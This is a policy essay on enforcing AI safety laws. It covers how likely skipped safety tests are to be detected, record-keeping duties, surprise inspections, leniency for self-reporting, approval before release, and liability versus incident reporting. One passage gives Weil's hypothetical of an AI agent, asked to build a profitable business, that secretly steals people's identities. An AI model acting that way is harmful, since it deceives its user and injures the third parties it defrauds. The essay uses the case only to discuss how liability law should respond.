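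The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic check on compliance. The first year largely fits that warning. Reporters and a watchdog raised the issue of the tiers, and Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack.

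If outsiders notice every missing tier, and the state sues over one in five and wins half of those cases, the sanction probability is 10%. Better detection cannot raise it, but a prosecutor who sued every time could raise it to 50%. If only 6% of skipped safety tests come to light, roughly the share of corporate frauds that employees expose, the same odds of a lawsuit and a win give a sanction probability of 0.6%. Even if the state sued over every skipped test it heard about and never lost, 94% of skipped tests would still go unpunished.

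## Which safety obligations can be enforced, and how could the odds be raised?

A prosecutor cannot punish a skipped safety test that nobody has reported. Lawmakers can improve detection or write rules that are easier to check. Either way, they need to know which detection methods suit which rules.

This table rates each combination based on the evidence about each method. High means the method would probably reveal most violations, medium means it would reveal a fair share, and low means it would miss nearly all of them. The ratings for records and audits assume that someone has the legal power to see the company's files.

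| Means of detection | Data rule | Scale rule | Procedure rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests of the model | Medium: they can flag large collections but not single texts | Low: a model's ability is a poor guide to the computing behind it | Low: a skipped test leaves no trace in the model | Low: they can only hint at data missing from a summary |
| Planted marks and recited passages | Medium: strong proof, but only for marked or memorised text | Low: they carry no information about computing | Low: they can expose training on test questions, but not a missing test | Low: they help only with false claims about data or scores |
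| Records and computing data | Medium: files often name the sources, but a small addition can stay off the list | High: a large run needs chips, power and often a cloud company's bills | Medium: logs show what staff did, unless someone forged them | Medium: investigators can compare a report with the results behind it |
| Audits | Medium: samples can reveal heavy use of forbidden data | Medium: auditors can compare computing capacity with declared runs | Medium: sampling catches careless lapses but seldom forgeries | Medium: auditors can read what the company redacted |
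| Whistleblowers | Medium: many staff know about a large collection | Medium: many staff know about a large run, but few know its total size | Low: a handful of people may know, and they risk their jobs and shares | Medium: staff can compare a public report with what they saw |
| Members of the public | Low: a model comes with no list of its training texts | Low: satellite images show data centres, not programs | Low: outsiders see the promise but not the work | High for a missing report, low for a false one |

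An authority could enforce scale rules and the duty to publish fairly well with existing methods. Procedure rules, which cover most promises about testing and safeguards, have no high ratings, and both of their medium ratings require access that outsiders seldom have. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far outsiders can verify safety claims, compares the access they would need with the best access that evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. That access was too limited to check every claim in any of the paper's cases. The comparison involves some judgment, and it predates the European Commission's power to demand access, so it reflects what companies volunteered more than what a law could require.

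### How chances combine

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If two independent checks have chances p₁ and p₂ of catching the same violation, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the developer skipped two of its promised safety tests, an auditor who samples its decisions has about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the omissions. There is also about a 10% chance that at least one of the five employees who know will report it. Together, these give about a 42% chance of detection.

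The formula doesn't hold if the same deception can defeat both checks. A manager who forges the paperwork may also choose a team that will keep quiet. The combined chance would stay at 36% if employees spoke up only in cases the auditor would have caught anyway, and could reach 46% if the two checks never caught the same case.

A developer can also choose how to break the rule. It could leave the untested model off the list it gives the auditor and use it only inside the company. The audit would then miss the violation, leaving only the 10% chance of a report. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a rational violator will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught.

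This changes where an authority should spend money. If better audits raised the auditor's chance of detection from 36% to 80%, a developer that hid the model would still face only a 10% risk of being caught. If inspectors instead compared electricity use with declared projects, and had a 30% chance of noticing the hidden model that way, that risk would rise to 37%.

If the Commission fines one in four of the violations it learns of, as assumed earlier, a €900 million fine deters violations that gain the developer up to about €95 million where the chance of detection is 42%, but only up to €22.5 million where it is 10%. Hiding a violation also costs money, which Baker and colleagues leave out of their rule for simplicity. If secrecy cost the developer €80 million in lost sales and extra computing, skipping the test openly would be cheaper on average, and better audits would matter again.

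### Records that must exist

A company can make a skipped safety test harder to prove by keeping no records or destroying them. Suppose investigators can prove a skipped test 80% of the time when the files survive and 20% when they do not. Destroying the files then cuts the company's risk of being caught by three-quarters. A law can reverse that incentive by requiring certain records and presuming a breach when they are missing, unless the company can show otherwise. The presumed breach has to carry the same fine as a proven one, or the company will destroy the files and pay the smaller amount.

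Arms control offers a precedent. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an agreement can define the refusal itself as a violation.

Breaching the duty would need to carry its own fine, since negligence law requires an injury. As Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), a driver who runs a red light without hurting anyone may get a ticket but has not committed negligence.

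Fear of lawsuits can even discourage companies from keeping records. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how this happened in cybersecurity. When an insured company suffers an attack, its insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Those lawyers sometimes do not want a written record of which safeguards were in place, because the victims might use it in court. Insurers have therefore struggled to learn which safeguards work.

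A presumption can also lead to fines for honest companies with messy files. Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of fining a violator and the chance of fining an innocent company. If a presumption raised the first from 4% to 12% and the second from 1% to 3%, the gap would triple from three percentage points to nine. But a vague duty to record "everything relevant" might raise the second to 10%, which would shrink the gap to two points and make the law deter less than before. The duty should therefore specify a few records, such as the results of each promised test, the date and the person who approved the release.

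Forged records defeat the presumption. A developer could make later forgery harder by sending the authority a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the file is created, as in proof-of-learning, though the fingerprint would not show that the original was accurate.

### Notice and surprise visits

If developers had to notify the authority before a large training run, inspectors would know where and when to go. An unannounced run would also be a violation in itself, so if the authority found one through a cloud company's bills, it could act without working out what the run was for.

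A developer might avoid the duty by splitting the work. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the developer could perform 0.7 × 10^26 on computers the authority knows about and another 0.7 × 10^26 on others. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit, which would make both parts subject to the duty.

Requiring notice risks exposing company secrets. Baker and colleagues regard descriptions of what a company computes as highly sensitive, because they contain its models and methods, but they consider lists of its data centres much less useful to rivals. A notice could therefore state the size, place, dates and planned safety tests, and omit the method. Notice would also become less useful over time. As chips multiply and training methods improve, a given ability needs less hardware, so a fixed threshold would catch more small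 companies while missing dangerous models trained with little computing. Baker and colleagues expect such checks to work only near the frontier, where they could give society time to prepare defences.

Surprise inspections work well only if the evidence survives until the inspector arrives. Suppose a skipped test leaves visible signs for 60 days, after which staff have moved on and deleted the working files. One visit a year, on a random day, has a 16% chance of falling within those 60 days. With four random visits, the chance that at least one does is 51%. If the law made the company keep the files for a year, a single annual visit would always come in time, though the inspector would still have to spot the problem. Announced visits are much less effective because the company can tidy up first.

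The best evidence for inspections comes from other industries, including inspections of randomly chosen workplaces in California and surprise checks in Gujarat. The AI industry is more concentrated, which Curl and Rozenshtein observe makes an industry easier to regulate because there are fewer companies to watch. Visiting five developers four times a year, with five inspectors spending two weeks on each visit, would take 200 weeks of work, or between four and five full-time jobs. It would be harder to find inspectors with the right skills than to pay for them.

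Curl and Rozenshtein also suggest that well-publicised enforcement may matter more for what other companies learn from it than for its effect on the company punished. That is a reason to publish inspection results, as America's workplace safety agency did in press releases.

### Reports from third parties

The strongest evidence that outside reports prevent cheating comes from Danish income tax. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment in which inspectors thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The following year, the authorities sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

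The audits showed that people concealed almost none of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported, but a substantial part of the income that no third party reported. The earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that no third party reported. They made no difference to third-party-reported income because people already declared almost all of it.

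The same tax law covered both kinds of income, so different penalties probably don't explain the difference in compliance. People seem to have complied where they expected to be caught. This is good evidence that detection can be the binding constraint, and it shows that a routine flow of information can achieve more than the threat of an inspection.

A cloud company could fill the bank's role for scale rules by reporting every customer that used more than a set number of chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for international agreements. Under their proposal, a cloud company that reported a violation would help show who was responsible, and one that kept quiet would look complicit. But developers that own their data centres have no cloud company to report them, and a cloud company that has invested in its customer has less reason than a bank to report honestly.

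The comparison is weaker for procedure rules. An employer knows what it paid, while a cloud company cannot see whether its customer ran a safety test. The closest equivalent would be an outside laboratory that ran the test and sent the results to the authority and the developer at the same time. The developer could then not leave out a bad result, but it could still choose which model to submit.

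### Lower penalties for those who confess

An authority can also learn of violations by charging less to companies that report themselves. A company that faces a 10% chance of a €900 million fine expects to lose €90 million. If it could settle the matter by confessing and paying €85 million, it would save money by doing so. Deterrence would hardly change, and the authority would learn of the problem without an investigation. In general, a company has a reason to confess if the reduced fine r is no larger than the expected penalty:

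r ≤ pF

A much smaller r would make breaking the rule cheaper, so an authority that sets r too low may encourage the violations it wants reported.

The formula also shows why confessions cannot replace detection. If only 0.6% of skipped tests in California ended in a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be $6,000. A company that confessed in return for a 99% discount would pay $10,000, so a company that cared only about the fine would stay silent.

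Most of the evidence comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Many countries offer leniency to the first member that confesses. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, predicted how the number of discovered cartels would change if leniency worked. Discoveries should jump at first, as members confess, and then fall, as fewer companies form cartels. Twenty years of American cases fit that pattern, which suggests that leniency improved both detection and deterrence.

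Brenner, however, also in 2009, found no evidence that the European Union's leniency programme was effective. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications came after the Department of Justice had already opened an investigation. That fits the formula, since an investigation raises p and makes confession worthwhile, but it means that the number of confessions overstates how many cartels leniency uncovered.

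Unlike an AI developer that skips a test, a cartel member also has partner companies that can betray it. In laboratory games where the first player to report gets immunity, a heavy fine strongly deterred cheating even with no chance of outside detection, because players feared that a partner would report first. Lawmakers could create a similar fear inside an AI company by making the responsible managers personally liable and offering immunity to the first to come forward, and the size of the fine would then matter a great deal.

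Leniency might help most with honest mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own grading errors when no law appeared to punish such errors, and reduced fines for self-reporting could encourage companies to keep disclosing them once a law does. But even a reduced fine can discourage a company from looking for errors, so leniency works better alongside a duty to search, such as a fixed number of random checks on each training run.

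A more generous version offers companies immunity from lawsuits in return for audits and disclosure, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls a "carrot". In principle, a company that cannot be sued has less reason to hide problems. But victims lose their claims, so the public has to get real scrutiny in exchange, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* questions whether it would. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five independent organisations whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them. Developers typically choose and pay their certifier under such schemes, so lenient certifiers will attract more business. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected under-reported pollution.

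### Approval before release

A law could also forbid the release of a frontier model until an authority approves it. This would do more than any of the other measures to shift the burden of missing evidence onto the developer. Missing evidence usually protects the developer in a lawsuit or prosecution, but under an approval system it would delay the release, giving the developer a strong reason to produce it. Releasing a model without approval would also be a violation that anyone could see.

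Requiring approval before release solves the detection problem only for the release itself. Officials would still have to decide whether the evidence was true, and the developer would supply most of it. Models that a company uses only internally would not need approval unless the law covered them too. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that approval requires officials to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones when experts disagree about both. He also thinks a company has little reason to keep improving a system once it has permission to sell it.

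If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a 60-day delay costs its developer about $330 million, hundreds of times the fines in the American state laws. Developers would be tempted to describe new models as updates to old ones to avoid the delay. An authority would need a clear definition of a new model and enough staff to decide quickly.

### Liability or transparency

Weil would rather rely on lawsuits than on any of these measures, and wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues see it as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. Weil argues that politicians cannot agree on which precautions to require because experts disagree so widely about the risks, but that a court only has to deal with harm that has happened. Companies facing liability would look for useful precautions themselves, including ones no regulator had thought of.

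Weil thinks ordinary negligence law would not achieve this. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have done less damage. He expects courts to ask whether AI developers followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built the system at all. He therefore prefers strict liability, and in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* he compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. For disasters too large to insure, he relies on punitive damages.

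Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies the idea to AI agents. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be wrongful for a person, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

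Victims must still know who harmed them, and after a crime committed with AI they may not. Polinsky and Shavell treat this knowledge as a main factor in choosing between private lawsuits and public enforcement. Private suits work well when victims naturally know who is responsible, as after most accidents, but public enforcement is often better when finding the offender takes effort.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability would make AI much safer, mainly because of insurers. Greater liability would lead AI companies to buy insurance, so insurers would decide which safeguards those companies need. Insurers tried to play this role in cybersecurity for more than two decades, largely without success. They judged customers by long questionnaires that missed important technical details and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security seldom made insurance cheaper.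 Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to demand symbolic safeguards that help in court but do little for safety.

Insurers may not want the role. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer California's emphasis on reporting. Mandatory incident reports would show how often AI systems fail and which safeguards help. Cybersecurity lacked this information because companies kept most attacks quiet. Their argument is strongest as a case for collecting data. Reporting is a weaker way to make a particular company behave, because the company can leave out what it does not want known, as California alleges in its suit against OpenAI.

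The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft policy report, said that many of its transparency proposals would also make liability work better. A victim can learn from an incident report whom to sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to act on what it reports. But that prospect could also make companies reluctant to write things down, so liability should be paired with a duty to keep records.

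### Surveillance, leaks and small companies

Every measure that makes violations easier to detect gives somebody more power to monitor others. A duty on cloud companies to report their customers could expose ordinary businesses and researchers. Baker and colleagues, who support stronger verification, warn that unrestrained verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to the largest projects and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Curl and Rozenshtein add that large companies in concentrated industries may gain enough influence to weaken the authorities that oversee them.

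Technical design can reduce leaks. An inspector's program could examine a model on the developer's computers and release only a pass or a fail, which would leave little for a spy to steal. The developer could check the program's code beforehand to make sure it did nothing else. But the inspector would have to keep the test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise prepare the model for them.

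Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that differing state rules on AI would put small companies at a disadvantage. A $1 million compliance bill is trivial for the largest developers but is 5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 million. Weil replies that strict liability requires no paperwork that could vary between states, but this does not apply to records, notices and inspections, which consist largely of paperwork. Exempting small companies, as the states do for some duties, solves the cost problem, but Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only the established companies may shift activity to less scrupulous ones.

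### Easy to check, or worth checking

Lawmakers who care about enforcement will be drawn to rules that are easy to check, but those rules may do little for safety. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own subject. A model could still be dangerous even if an inspector verified that it took less than a certain amount of computing to train, or that it scored below some limit on a test.

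A safety rule's value depends on how many more developers comply because of it and how much risk their compliance removes. Suppose 60% of developers already publish a safety report, and strict enforcement would raise the share to 100%. If publishing removes 1% of the risk from a developer's model, the rule removes 0.4% of the total risk. Suppose also that 60% of developers test their models thoroughly and fix what they find, and that weak enforcement would raise the share only to 70%. If this work removes 20% of the risk from a developer's model, the testing rule removes 2% of the total risk, five times as much as the publishing rule.

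When a rule is badly enforced, honest developers pay for the tests while dishonest ones save the money, and the honest ones may eventually stop complying. So it is usually better to make a useful rule easier to check. For example, a rule could require developers to run a named test on every new model, including internal ones, and send the raw results to an outside laboratory within a week. An inspector could then check whether the laboratory has the results.

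That precision carries a risk, because companies will work towards whatever the inspector measures. Volkswagen's cars passed a precise and routinely enforced test. A named AI test can also go out of date within months, and a developer may neglect dangers it does not cover. Baker and colleagues recommend regular review of technical limits for this reason. A legislature could also keep a general duty of reasonable care alongside the specific one, so that passing the test would not excuse a developer that ignored a danger its own staff had found.
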